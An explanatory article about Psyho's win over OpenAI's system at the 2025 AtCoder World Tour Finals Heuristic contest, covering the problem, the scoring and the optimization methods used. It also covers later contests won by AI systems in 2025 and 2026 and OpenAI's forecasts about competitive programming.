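# Psyho's win over OpenAI at the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals Heuristic contest

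## The contest, its problem and its scoring

On 16 July 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, won a ten-hour programming championship in Tokyo against eleven other people and an AI system from OpenAI, where he had once worked. The AI finished second, as heise online reported in *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). The result drew attention largely because it looked like one of the last wins of its kind. Ars Technica wrote that the feat "may soon become impossible", in a report that Slashdot quoted in *Exhausted Man Defeats AI Model In World Coding Championship* (2025).

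### AtCoder and its finals

AtCoder is a Japanese company that runs programming contests on its website and keeps an archive of more than 5,000 past problems. Once a year it brings its strongest users to Tokyo for the AtCoder World Tour Finals. For 2025, AtCoder offered 24 places, twelve in an Algorithm division and twelve in a Heuristic division, and paid for flights and hotels. Dębiak won the Heuristic division.

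AtCoder invited the twelve people who earned the most points in its regular contests during 2024. The top thirty in each contest that counted earned points on a fixed scale, with 100 for first place, 75 for second, 60 for third, 26 for tenth and 1 for thirtieth. One win was worth almost four tenth places, so someone who won occasionally could outrank someone who placed more consistently. A four-hour contest counted as much as a two-week one, but AtCoder changed this for the 2026 finals by halving the weight of short contests.

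OpenAI did not qualify in this way. It sponsored the finals, and AtCoder (2025) announced an exhibition match called "Humans vs AI" between an OpenAI system and the finalists. AtCoder held no open contest alongside the final, so the AI's second place is out of thirteen.

### Heuristic contests and how people attack them

In an algorithm contest, every problem has an exact answer, and a program either finds it or fails. The 2025 Algorithm final lasted 300 minutes and had five problems worth between 800 and 2,000 points each (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm*, 2025). Contestants earn points for each problem they solve, and time penalties break ties.

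A heuristic contest has one problem, and nobody can compute its best answer in a practical amount of time, so the goal, as AtCoder describes it, is to make a better solution. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) describes one past task that gave contestants a large set of pickup and delivery requests on a map. Their programs had to choose a certain number of requests and plan a route that made every pickup before its drop-off. Any legal route earned a score, and shorter routes scored better. About 1,000 people typically enter each of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, which last either about four hours or one to two weeks. The final lasted ten hours.

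Each contestant writes a program that must solve many versions of the puzzle that the contestant has never seen, with a few seconds for each. The program searches for a good answer to each version, and the contestant spends hours searching for a better program.

The program's search often starts with a greedy answer, built by taking the step that looks best at each point without looking ahead. In a contest where the player opens treasure boxes with weapons, miiitomi's program, described in *Weakpoint 解説*, started by repeatedly picking the available weapon and unopened box that gave the most damage. When no weapon was available, it attacked the weakest box with bare hands. The second half of the program then improved this complete but mediocre answer.

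The simplest way to improve an answer is local search, which makes a small change, keeps it if the score improves, undoes it if not, and repeats. CS50's *Optimization*, the notes for a Harvard course, shows the weakness of this method with a map of four houses and two hospitals, where the goal is to minimize the total distance from each house to its nearest hospital. Moving one hospital a step at a time reduces the total from 17 to 11. The search then stops because no single step improves on 11, although an arrangement with a total of 9 is a few steps away.

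Simulated annealing gets around this by sometimes accepting a change for the worse. The name comes from metalworking, where a smith heats metal and lets it cool slowly. If a change makes the answer worse by an amount Δ, the program keeps it anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a number called the temperature. T starts high and falls as time runs out. takumi152 (2025), in *AtCoder Heuristic First-step Vol.1 講義スライド(山登り法・焼きなまし法編)*, the slides of a beginners' lesson, gives a common schedule:

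T = T_start^(1−t) × T_end^t

Here t is the fraction of the time already used. In the slides' example, the temperature starts at 1,000, falls to 100 halfway through, and ends at 10. A change that worsens the answer by 100 has about a 90% chance of being kept at the start, 37% at the midpoint, and roughly one in 22,000 at the end. The program therefore explores widely early on and is doing ordinary local search by the end.

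Minaiev, who admits to having little experience of such contests, writes in *Converging on Simulated Annealing* that almost every winner has probably used annealing. Minaiev was confused by the many conflicting tutorials and took the formulas from Psyho's contest code. The method fits in about twenty lines, but the programmer still has to make most of the decisions. Minaiev tried it on a route through 100 cities and found that a low starting temperature trapped the program in a poor route, while a high one wasted time on random shuffling. Speed mattered at least as much. Careful rewriting raised the number of changes the program could try from 10 million to 90 million a second, and cut the expected time to find the best route from about 16 seconds to under two.

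Besides annealing, another standard tool is beam search, which builds an answer step by step while keeping several promising partial answers. Applying one of these methods fairly directly sometimes works in short contests, but as Imajuku and colleagues point out, a high score still takes reasoning about the particular problem and a great deal of testing. A contestant writes a version, runs it on practice inputs, watches the results in a visualizer (a tool that draws the program's answer on screen), and changes something. Long contests allow a week or more for this, but the finalists in Tokyo had one working day.

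### The 2025 problem

At nine in the morning, the finalists saw the problem, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*. Between 10 and 100 robots start at random positions on a 30-by-30 grid, each with its own random destination. The grid may already contain one or two long walls. The program has to bring all the robots to their destinations with as few commands as possible.

Before the first command, the program may add any number of walls between neighbouring cells without penalty. It also assigns each robot to exactly one group. The walls and groups then stay fixed.

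The robots then move by individual or group commands. An individual command moves one robot one cell up, down, left or right. A group command moves every robot in a group one cell in the same direction, and it counts the same as an individual command. A robot stays where it is if a wall or another robot is in the way. Within a group, the robots at the front move first, so a line of adjacent robots can advance together.

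In a small example with invented positions, three robots start at the left edge of an open floor, each in a different row. Robot A has to go six cells to the right, B four and C two.

- With individual commands only, the program needs 6 + 4 + 2 = 12.
- With all three in one group, two group commands bring C home and move the others along. B then needs two more steps and A four, which makes eight commands.
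- Now add one wall just to the right of C's destination. Four group commands bring B home, and C, which arrives after two of them, simply stands against the wall for the rest. A needs two more steps. The total is six, and no plan can do better, since A alone needs six.

The wall substitutes for an individual instruction to stop. This matters because any later command to a robot's group can push the robot off its destination, and only its final position counts.

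The same trick is very hard to plan with a hundred robots. They need to travel in different directions, and a wall that stops one in the right place may block another. The best groups and the best walls depend on each other, and the order of commands depends on both. Moving robots in groups can still save many commands, though. Two random cells on a 30 by 30 grid are about 20 steps apart on average, so steering a hundred robots one at a time would take roughly 2,000 commands. Each command that usefully moves a dozen robots replaces a dozen of those.

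The program has two seconds to produce the whole plan, walls and groups included.

### How the scoring works

Each test case is one grid with its robots. The program's absolute score on a case is

T + 100 × (sum of the robots' remaining distances)

where T is the number of commands and the remaining distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns between a robot's final position and its destination. Lower is better. A robot one cell short adds as much as 100 extra commands, whereas on an open grid even a walk from corner to corner takes only 58. It therefore nearly always pays to get every robot home, and among programs that do so the score is just the number of commands.

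AtCoder then turns the absolute score into a relative score:

round(10^9 × MIN / YOUR)

YOUR is the program's absolute score on the case, and MIN is the lowest absolute score any competitor got on it. Suppose the best program solves a case in 100 commands and another takes 120. The first gets 1,000,000,000 points and the second 833,333,333. If a third competitor solves the case in 90, the first program drops to 900,000,000 and the second to 750,000,000, although neither program has changed.

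The formula uses a ratio, so a case with ten robots can earn as many points as a case with a hundred. Saving 10 commands out of 100 is worth the same as saving 100 out of 1,000. A program that does very well on crowded grids but poorly on sparse ones therefore loses many points.

More oddly, an entrant who does badly overall can change the order of the others. The table shows this with three invented entrants on two cases, with points in billions.

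| Entrant | Commands, case 1 | Commands, case 2 | Total without Z | Total with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 118 | 1.847 | 1.347 |
| Y | 120 | 100 | 1.833 | 1.417 |
| Z | 50 | 400 | – | 1.250 |

Z comes last, but its excellent answer to case 1 reduces what everyone else can earn there. This also shrinks X's advantage on that case, so Y moves ahead. Over thousands of cases, a reversal like this is unlikely unless two entrants are very close. Still, adding an AI to the field can change every human's points, and AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning (System Test) Editorial* (2025) links to two sets of detailed standings, one with OpenAI and one without.

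The live standings came from a provisional test of 50 cases, and the final ranking came from a system test of 2,000 cases that AtCoder ran after the contest. With forty times as many cases, the random error in a program's average is about six times smaller, so a narrow lead in the live standings was weaker evidence than the same lead in the final ranking. In the problem statement, AtCoder published a digital fingerprint of the file that generates the 2,000 cases, so anyone could check afterwards that nobody had swapped the file.

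A perfect final score would be 2 trillion points (2,000 × 10^9), which a program could reach only by having the best answer on every case. Dębiak finished with about 1.812 trillion and OpenAI's system with about 1.655 trillion, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). These are 91% and 83% of the maximum, so even the winner fell short of the best known answer on many cases.

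### Rules and prizes

According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), contestants could use any programming language available on AtCoder and resubmit without penalty, but they had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, which allows about 120 in ten hours. Tests on their own machines did not count as submissions. AtCoder supplied an input generator and a visualizer that showed animations and let contestants move the robots by hand. It banned contestants from discussing ideas or sharing pictures of their results before the contest ended.

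Only the last submission that compiled counted in the live standings and the system test, even if an earlier one was better. This rule also made versions awkward to compare. A contestant's submissions page showed only total absolute scores, so to learn what an older program would earn against the current field, the contestant had to resubmit it, replacing the newer one.

A plan that was illegal or took more than two seconds to compute scored zero on that case, and AtCoder excluded it when calculating MIN. Annealing programs risked exceeding the time limit because they usually run until just before it. AtCoder warned that programs run several percent slower in the system test than in the provisional one, because so many run at the same time, and advised contestants to leave a margin.

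The winner received 500,000 yen, the runner-up 200,000 and the third-placed finalist 100,000. The Algorithm division paid the same, and AtCoder doubled the first prize in both divisions for 2026.

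## The ten-hour match of 16 July 2025

### The two sides

Przemysław Dębiak had been entering programming contests for about twenty years. According to the University of Warsaw (2025), where he studied computer science, he reached the final of Google Code Jam in 2006, came second in the Imagine Cup that year and won it in 2007. In 2008 he won the marathon category at the TopCoder Open. Of these contests, that one was the most similar to the Tokyo contest, because TopCoder's marathons are long optimization contests.

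Psyho had previously worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop and train OpenAI Five, a system for playing the video game Dota 2 against human teams, according to the Korean journalist 홍 (2026) in *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*. His hobbies included competitive programming, logic puzzles and escape rooms, and he built an escape room himself.

OpenAI's entrant competed under the name OpenAIAHC. It worked without human help for the full ten hours, under the same rules as the other contestants, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. OpenAI did not reveal which model it was, but Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) calls it an internal model trained to be especially strong at reasoning.

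Many reports compared OpenAI's entrant to o3, a reasoning model that the company had released in April 2025. PC Gamer's *'Humanity has prevailed (for now!)' says former OpenAI employee* (2025), which relies on Ars Technica, describes a custom model similar to o3, and heise online describes a specially adapted one. Neither explains what OpenAI had customized. The comparison may have little basis. The company statement that PC Gamer reprints mentions o3 only as an example of models that already ranked in the top 100 of such contests, and does not compare the Tokyo entrant to it.

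OpenAI also did not say how much computing power the entrant used, how many copies of the model worked at once, or how much its developers had prepared it for AtCoder's problems. All three could have greatly affected the result.

### The course of the match

The contest ran from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., and AtCoder streamed it on YouTube. The day before, atcoder_official (2025) wrote in *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* that the stream would include AI-generated explanations of the contestants' code.

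The model took an early lead, fell behind around the middle of the contest, and soon caught up. Dębiak overtook it only at the very end. This sequence comes from two reports in The Decoder, one published at the time and the other, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, in 2026. Understanding AI adds that the model led for most of the ten hours. None of these accounts gives clock times or the scores at which the lead changed, so the match can't be reconstructed hour by hour from them.

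The live standings were also an imperfect guide to who was ahead. AtCoder recalculated them whenever a new submission arrived, so two contestants could swap places because a third had found a better answer to a few cases. Contestants could also delay submitting their improvements. Someone who tested improvements privately and rarely submitted them would look worse in the standings than they were, so a late jump to first place does not necessarily mean a late breakthrough.

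After the match, Dębiak posted on X that he had slept ten hours in three days and was "barely alive". heise online attributes his exhaustion to several competitions in a row. In the same post he wrote that humanity had prevailed "(for now!)" and that the results were still provisional, though he thought his lead was big enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent brief congratulations.

### How Dębiak's program worked

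Dębiak judged that a program that planned the groups, the walls and the commands in detail would be too hard to finish in ten hours, so he fixed the groups and the route and searched over the walls. 홍 summarizes the solution he published after the contest:

1. Put all the robots in a single group.
2. Move this group along a set route.
3. Change the walls repeatedly to improve where the robots end up.
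4. Move the robots that have still not arrived one at a time.

One shared route can take a hundred robots to a hundred different places because walls block some robots and not others. On an open floor, every robot would shift by the same distance in the same direction. Suppose two robots start in the same column but in different rows, and the route is three steps right and then three steps left. The first robot has a clear path and ends where it began. The second can take only one step right before a wall stops it. It stands still for the next two commands, then walks three steps left and ends two cells to the left of its starting point.

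Every wall therefore makes some robots miss some commands, and the program has to find a set of walls that makes as many robots as possible miss the right ones. This is much easier to search than the full problem, because the program can add or remove a wall, replay the route, and check whether the result has improved. The result is also simple to measure. If the leftover robots have clear paths, the total number of commands is roughly the length of the route plus the distances those robots still have to move. With invented numbers, a route of 150 commands that leaves ten robots four cells short each would take about 190 commands in total, compared with about 2,000 for steering a hundred robots individually.

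Using a single group rules out plans in which different groups travel in different directions, and some of those plans may be better. Dębiak accepted this limitation because a simple method is quick to write, so the programmer can test and change it sooner and loses less time if the idea turns out to be wrong.

Psyho described the choice as intuition in an interview with the Polish news agency PAP that 홍 cites. He said that after enough contests he could see a promising direction without consciously working through every step. He recalled that other finalists covered several sheets of paper with calculations, while he had one sheet with a few doodles.

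OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable explanation of its model's program. It is therefore unclear whether the model also used a single group, searched over walls differently, or took another approach entirely. It is also unclear whether the model lost because its basic idea was worse or because it executed a similar idea less well.

### What the final scores mean

Dębiak scored 1,812,272,558,909 points in the system test, 9.5% more than OpenAI's model, which scored 1,654,675,725,406. (PC Gamer's figure for Dębiak is off by 30,000 points because of one wrong digit.) The test had 2,000 cases worth up to a billion points each, so Dębiak averaged 90.6% of the maximum and the model averaged 82.7%.

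This does not mean that his program used 9.5% fewer commands. On a single case where both programs bring every robot home, let D be the number of commands in Dębiak's answer and M the number in the model's. The ratio of their points is

(MIN / D) ÷ (MIN / M) = M / D

The best answer, MIN, cancels out. If M / D were 1.095 on every case, the model would use 9.5% more commands than Dębiak or, equivalently, Dębiak would use 8.7% fewer, since 1 / 1.095 is about 0.913.

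But the real cases differed from one another, so a lead in points is an even weaker guide to the number of commands. The table shows only two programs, both invented, and no other entrants.

| Program | Commands, case 1 | Commands, case 2 | Total commands | Points (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 340 | 440 | 1.882 |
| Q | 140 | 300 | 440 | 1.714 |

P and Q both use 440 commands, but P gets 9.8% more points because it saves 40 commands on the small case, where they are a larger share of the total, while Q saves 40 on the large one. Dębiak's total saving in commands could therefore be well above or below 9%, depending on which cases his program did better on.

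The averages do show how far both programs were from the best answers. If neither program scored zero on any case, Dębiak's absolute score was on average at least 10% higher than the best one reached by anybody, and the model's at least 21% higher. (These are the reciprocals of 0.906 and 0.827. The true averages can be higher but not lower.)

In AtCoder's separate standings without OpenAI, every person's total is at least as high as in the combined standings, because removing an entrant cannot lower the best remaining cost on a case.

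### Why the lead grew after the contest

In a post on 17 July, Dębiak said that his lead had grown from 5.5% on the provisional test to 9.5% on the system test. Almost all of the change seems to have come from a fall in the model's score. Briefly's *Developer beats AI in coding battle* (2025) gives the model's provisional score as around 43 billion out of a possible 50 billion, or 0.86 per case. A 5.5% lead then puts Dębiak at about 0.91. On the system test he still scored 0.91, while the model fell to 0.83.

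Chance could account for this four-point shift. If Dębiak's lead typically varied by 20 percentage points from one case to the next, an average over 50 cases would have a typical random error of 20 / √50, or about 2.8 points, and a four-point shift would be unremarkable. If the lead varied by only 10 points, the error would be about 1.4 points and the same shift would be surprising. The overall totals are not enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

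The model may also have tuned its program too closely to the 50 provisional cases. An entrant who submits many versions and keeps the one that scores best in the live standings is partly selecting for luck on those cases. Contestants could avoid this by testing on new cases, as many as they liked, made with AtCoder's input generator.

A third possibility is that the model's program exceeded the time limit on some cases, which was more likely in the slower system test. If it timed out, and so scored zero, on about 73 of the 2,000 cases and otherwise did as well as before, this alone would widen Psyho's lead from 5.5% to 9.5%. There is no evidence that this happened, but the totals fit this explanation as well as the other two.

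The larger test shows that Dębiak's program was better than OpenAI's on puzzles of this kind. He led by 9.5 points, and even if the lead varied by 20 points from case to case, the random error over 2,000 cases would be less than half a point. Understanding AI and heise online both call the win narrow, which fits the last hours of the contest but not the final scores.

### How equal the conditions were

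PC Gamer and heise online reported that the contestants used identical hardware, which heise online said AtCoder provided. This was certainly true of the judging, where AtCoder ran every submitted program on its own system with the same two-second limit. OpenAI therefore could not give its program a longer search by paying for more computing power.

AtCoder's problem page offered the input generator and visualizer as downloads, including a ready-made Windows version, which only makes sense if contestants did some of their testing on their own computers while writing their programs. AtCoder's published contest rules do not regulate that equipment. A large reasoning model needs specialized chips in a data centre, so "identical hardware" can hardly have covered the computing that produced the model's code.

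Extra computing power helps a contestant even when the final program has to run on a standard machine. Testing one version on 2,000 practice cases at two seconds each takes 67 minutes on a single processor core, a little over eight minutes on an eight-core laptop, and four seconds on a thousand-core cluster. A contestant with the cluster could compare hundreds of versions in the time a laptop user needs for a few, and could detect much smaller improvements. It is not known whether OpenAI's entrant had comparable computing power. Dębiak said that one of AI's strengths is that it can try changes in several directions at once.

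An OpenAI researcher described the company's 2026 entrant as a model with a small harness (the software that lets a model run, test and submit code) for increasing test-time compute, the computing power it uses while working on a problem. The researcher added that the entrant had no internet access, according to The Decoder. There is no similar description of the 2025 entrant.

The visualizer gave the human finalists an advantage, because watching the robots move is a good way to see why a plan fails. It is unclear whether the model could use these pictures. It is also unclear what else the finalists could consult. ITC.ua's *Humans are still better* reports that they had no external libraries or documentation, but AtCoder's problem page does not mention such a ban. The page also links to the Rust programming language's website for contestants who want to build the tools themselves.

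OpenAI's sponsorship calls for some caution because AtCoder was judging an entrant whose developer was helping to pay for the event. The published fingerprint of the test file guarded against anyone swapping the cases afterwards, but it could not show who had seen the problem beforehand. There is no sign of favouritism, and the sponsor lost. The choice of event is a more likely source of bias. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the Algorithm division, according to Understanding AI, and the company competed only in the Heuristic one. The second place therefore shows what the model could do in a format that suited it, and is weak evidence of its ability in competitive programming generally.

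One contest is a small sample. If all thirteen entrants had been equally good, each would have had about a 15% chance of finishing in the top two. The model's placing suggests that it was better than a typical finalist, but does not prove it. Dębiak's first place is also limited evidence of skill, although his record makes luck a less likely explanation. Twelve humans competed against one AI, so the humans had more chances to produce a winner. In his analysis after the match, Dębiak warned against drawing firm conclusions from a single contest.

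### The organizers' view and OpenAI's

Yoichi Iwata, the contest's administrator, praised Dębiak's approach and said the AI was faster at raw optimization but "fell short of human creativity". ITC.ua, which reports the remark, says the winning method used shortcuts and informed guesses, but so does every program in a heuristic contest, including the model's.

Iwata's judgement fits better with the decision to use one group and a set route. After that, Dębiak's program mostly did raw optimization too, trying one arrangement of walls after another. The creative step was seeing how much walls alone could achieve. It is hard to check whether the model missed that step without an account of its program. The model could also have finished second if it had found the same idea but implemented it badly.

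OpenAI was pleased with the result. Its spokesperson told Ars Technica that it was, as far as the company knew, "the first top-three placement in a premier coding/math contest". PC Gamer points to a possible earlier example from 2024, when two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached a silver-medal score in a leading mathematics competition. However, they had not officially entered, and a silver medal there does not mean second place. The spokesperson also said that events like AtCoder let OpenAI test how well its models plan over long periods and improve their answers by trial and error. The match supports this to some extent, because the model regained a lost lead hours into the contest without human help.

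## Later contests in which AI finished first

### AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058

On 14 December 2025, five months after the Tokyo final, the AI system ALE-Agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 against 804 human participants. AtCoder had given the agent's developer, the Japanese company Sakana AI, special permission to enter it in regular contests. The contest lasted four hours, and running the agent cost about $1,300.

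Contestants had to write a program that planned 500 steps of production in an imaginary apple business, choosing which machines to upgrade and in what order. Some machines made apples and others built those machines, with several types to choose from. An early investment could return many times its value, much as interest compounds.

According to AtCoder's Yoichi Iwata, the hard part was choosing which lines of machines to invest in. A search that changes one step at a time has trouble revising that choice. In a made-up example, ten upgrades to line A yield 1,000 apples and ten to line B yield 1,500, but five to each yield only 600 because neither line grows large enough. Switching from A to B one upgrade at a time takes the search through a series of worse plans. Simulated annealing accepts some losses, but here it would have to accept several in a row. Replacing all ten upgrades at once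 avoids these intermediate plans.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, expected good programs to compare many overall plans quickly and then use annealing to refine the promising ones. ALE-Agent's program let the annealing change the overall plan too:

1. It built varied starting plans with a greedy method that had adjustable settings and some randomness. The method gave credit to machines that were not running yet, which Sakana AI calls "virtual power". A greedy method that counts only current output would undervalue such machines.
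2. It improved the plan with small changes, such as altering one step or swapping two.
3. It mixed in three kinds of large change, each of which used the greedy method to rebuild much of the plan.
4. It saved time with precomputed tables and a fast simulation, so it could try more plans before the time limit.

The large changes raised the score significantly. Sakana AI calls the algorithm novel, but the human runner-up, yosupo, also used large changes. Iwata thinks the agent's advantage came from rebuilding plans in more varied ways.

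ALE-Agent is software that directs language models from other companies. In the December version, the models wrote several programs at the same time, and the agent selected the best. The models then summarized the lessons from these trials, which the agent used in the next round of programs. Over the four hours, it made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, or about 20 a minute. The calls cost about $1,000, and most of the remaining cost was for rented computing power.

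The agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, then went straight to the top of the live standings. It traded the lead with yosupo, regained it about two and a half hours into the contest, and kept it until the end.

### How far ALE-Agent had come

In May 2025 an earlier version placed 154th in Contest 046 and 21st out of more than 1,000 in Contest 047, both four-hour contests, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. That version used one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its prompts described techniques that strong contestants often use, and it generated hundreds or thousands of candidate programs.

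In Contest 047 it rose from 82nd to 21st place by giving its annealing program a more varied set of changes to try, the same approach it later used to win Contest 058. But at that stage it sometimes failed to fix bugs, repeatedly exceeded the time limit because it misjudged how long its code would take, and kept refining parts of a program that hardly affected the score.

By December the agent had newer models and the step that turned past trials into lessons. Sakana AI believes this step, the larger number of calls and the built-in knowledge of the field were all important, but it has not established which contributed most. The newer models alone may explain much of the improvement.

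The agent's usual performance was also weaker than one win suggests. Sakana AI calculated from its results over several contests that the agent would have had a rating of 2592 as an ordinary contestant, which would rank it 66th among active users. The twelve people who qualified for the 2026 Heuristic final all had higher ratings, between 2904 and 3332, according to AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026).

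Beating 804 people in a regular contest isn't necessarily harder than beating twelve in the finals, because anyone can enter a regular contest but only the previous season's best qualify for the finals. The December field did include at least one contestant of that standard, yosupo, who qualified for the 2026 final.

Contest length matters more. Sakana AI estimates that in four hours a person can revise a program at most a dozen times, while an AI can revise it about 100 times and develop many versions in parallel. The May version struggled in two-week contests, where people have time to catch up, and on problems where annealing was a poor fit. The December win is therefore only modest evidence of how an AI would do in a ten-hour final, and weaker evidence of how it would do in a longer contest.

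The win counts against Iwata's explanation of Dębiak's 2025 victory, which was that the AI lacked human creativity. In December Iwata said that ALE-Agent had usually chosen methods the problem's author expected, but had gone beyond them this time. Nochide had expected the problem to be difficult for language models because a good greedy solution required insight from experiments. He found no sign of this insight in the agent's logs and thought humans were still better at that part. The agent instead reached a high score by trying a vast number of promising variations.

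### The 2026 Heuristic final

OpenAI returned to Tokyo in July 2026 for another exhibition match. The 2025 Heuristic final had lasted 10 hours. The 2026 final took two days, with a break in submissions from 22:00 on the first day to 08:00 on the second, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026).

The longer format gave people time to try more ambitious ideas and get some sleep. It may also have helped the AI, because the overnight rule stopped only submissions. A system left running could have spent those ten hours testing new versions, though it is not clear whether OpenAI's did.

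AtCoder offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen only to a contestant who beat the AI and finished first. With the ordinary first prize, that person would have received 1.6 million yen.

Dębiak was not one of the twelve finalists. AtCoder's list runs from second to thirteenth place in the qualifying ranking, so the first-place player did not take part, but the list does not include that player's name. Dębiak followed the finals and commented on them on X.

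Psyho's absence makes the match less of a rematch. In 2025 he was the only person to finish ahead of OpenAI's model, so without him the model would very probably have won that year too. The second-best human of 2025, terry_u16, returned, as did montplusa, who had come fifth among the humans. Another finalist, nikaj, gave "Not letting AI win" as his goal. When AtCoder asked yosupo which competitive programmers he respected, he said he had added ChatGPT Pro to the list.

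OpenAI's system finished first, but Dębiak, the only person who had beaten the AI in 2025, did not compete, so the size of the win is better evidence of progress than the placing. Understanding AI reports that Dębiak said the system had "completely demolished human competitors", even though the organizers had chosen a problem designed to help humans. The margin is hard to quantify. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict exactly. Improvements to a heuristic program usually become harder to find as it gets better, so extra days do not produce a proportional gain in points.

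### The 2026 Algorithm final

The next day OpenAI's system competed in the Algorithm division, which its models had not been good enough to enter a year earlier. Contestants had 420 minutes, two hours more than in 2025. AtCoder also ran a public mirror contest, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026), with the same point values.

The system solved all five problems and scored the maximum 8,300 points. The best human, tour1st, scored 4,300. According to The Decoder, no human solved C or E. Given the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), tour1st must therefore have solved A, B and D.

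| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | tour1st |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | solved in under an hour | solved |
| B | 900 | solved in under an hour | solved |
| C | 1,500 | solved in under an hour | not solved |
| D | 2,500 | solved after about three hours | solved |
| E | 2,500 | solved last | not solved |
| Total | 8,300 | 8,300 | 4,300 |

Two hours into the contest, the system had made several failed attempts at problems D and E, while no human had solved more than one problem. It solved D about an hour later and E after that.

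These two problems decided the match. The system took the lead by solving D and kept it. With only A, B and C, it would have finished on 3,300 points, 1,000 behind tour1st, who would then have won the Humanity Prevails Award.

Failed attempts have very little effect on the system's ranking, because each wrong submission adds only a five-minute penalty and penalties only break ties. Contestants also learn during the contest whether a submission is correct. These rules help a system that can produce many plausible solutions, although people can use them too.

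Dębiak saw the hours the AI spent on D and E as a sign of progress. He wrote that earlier systems tended either to find a solution quickly or to get nowhere, while this one could keep working on a difficult problem until it succeeded. He described AtCoder's onsite algorithm problems as requiring a lot of thought but relatively little code, and D and E as unusually hard even by that standard. The AI's advantage therefore came mostly from solving problems rather than from typing programs faster.

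People and the AI sometimes found different problems hard. The AI solved C in under an hour, while none of the twelve finalists solved it in seven hours. D took the AI much longer, but at least one finalist solved it. This may be partly tactical, because D was worth 1,000 points more than C, which gave finalists with limited time good reason to try D first.

Borys Minaiev, the OpenAI researcher who described the system's small harness and lack of internet access, is an ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models. On the contest's livestream, he compared the system's model to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release that week. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved every problem in under an hour, so Minaiev had expected a perfect score with less difficulty. He said OpenAI's systems could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

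The similarity to GPT-5.6 suggests that the win did not depend on a model far beyond what OpenAI was about to sell. Repeating the result could still have been expensive for a customer, because even a small harness can direct a very large amount of computing. Minaiev's description, as The Decoder reports it, includes no figure for the computing used.

OpenAI was again a sponsor, and the 4,000-point gap came from only two problems. Still, this result is easier to interpret than the Heuristic one because each solution to C or E either passed or failed AtCoder's tests, and other entrants' scores didn't affect the points. At the award ceremony, the organizers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each division.

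### The ICPC and the International Olympiad in Informatics

The Algorithm win had a precedent at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, a championship for university teams of three. OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems and would have placed first, The Decoder reports. GPT-5 solved eleven, and an experimental model solved the last, which no human team solved. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, an Nvidia system scored 535.4 points out of 600, while the top human scored 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system had the same time, submission and internet limits as the contestants, but it used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and ran unofficially, without the organizers' supervision. In five later runs with a more general method, the system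 averaged 521.72 points, and its lowest score was 495.0, slightly below the top human score.

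## The forecasts and how they turned out

In early 2025, two OpenAI executives predicted that AI would overtake the best competitive programmers by the end of the year. Sam Altman said that an unreleased reasoning model ranked among the world's top 50 and should reach number one by then, according to 21CTO's *OpenAI’s Secret Internal Model Rivals Top Programmers*.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, made a similar prediction on a podcast, which Digitimes reported on 17 March. The host had asked when AI would fully automate writing functional code, and mentioned an estimate of 99% by 2027. Weil expected it sooner. He then claimed more narrowly that 2025 would be the year when, "at least by the competitive coding benchmark, AI becomes better". Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* (2025) includes the benchmark qualifier in its text but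 not in its headline, and Digitimes left it out of its summary.

Weil pointed to how fast OpenAI's models had risen in the rankings. He placed o1-preview at about one millionth among the world's programmers, o1 at about 1,000th and o3 at 175th. Altman's top-50 model ranked higher still, but going from 50th to first is a bigger step than it looks, because the very best competitors differ widely in strength. Neither executive said which contests would decide who was number one.

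### Ratings, single contests and "number one"

The figure of 175th came from Codeforces, a website that holds frequent algorithm contests and rates contestants on their results. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3. For comparison, thezvi's *o3 oh my* quotes a rating of 2469 for the median gold medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI).

Ratings of this kind translate into odds. The probability that a contestant rated A finishes ahead of one rated B is roughly

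1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

By this formula, o3 would beat the median gold medallist about 82% of the time. Its chance against a person rated 3,500, which only a handful of people reach, would be about 1%. Altman joked at the announcement that one person at OpenAI was rated above 3,000. By the same formula, that person would beat o3 about 83% of the time.

OpenAI estimated its models' strength itself, and *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes that work. An internal model that never competes publicly has no official rank, so outsiders could not check whether it was 50th or later became first.

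A high rating also does not guarantee a win. Under the formula, a contestant rated 200 points above each of twelve equally strong rivals has a 76% chance of beating any one of them, but the usual extension to a whole field gives only a 21% chance of finishing first. OpenAI could therefore have had the strongest competitor in the world in July 2025 and still lost in Tokyo. Codeforces ratings are also a poor guide to heuristic contests, which reward different skills.

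"Better than all humans" is a much stricter standard, because an AI would have to reliably beat the best person in each kind of contest. The table shows how much the standard affects the verdict on a forecast for the end of 2025.

| Standard | When an AI first met it | Compared with the deadline |
|---|---|---|
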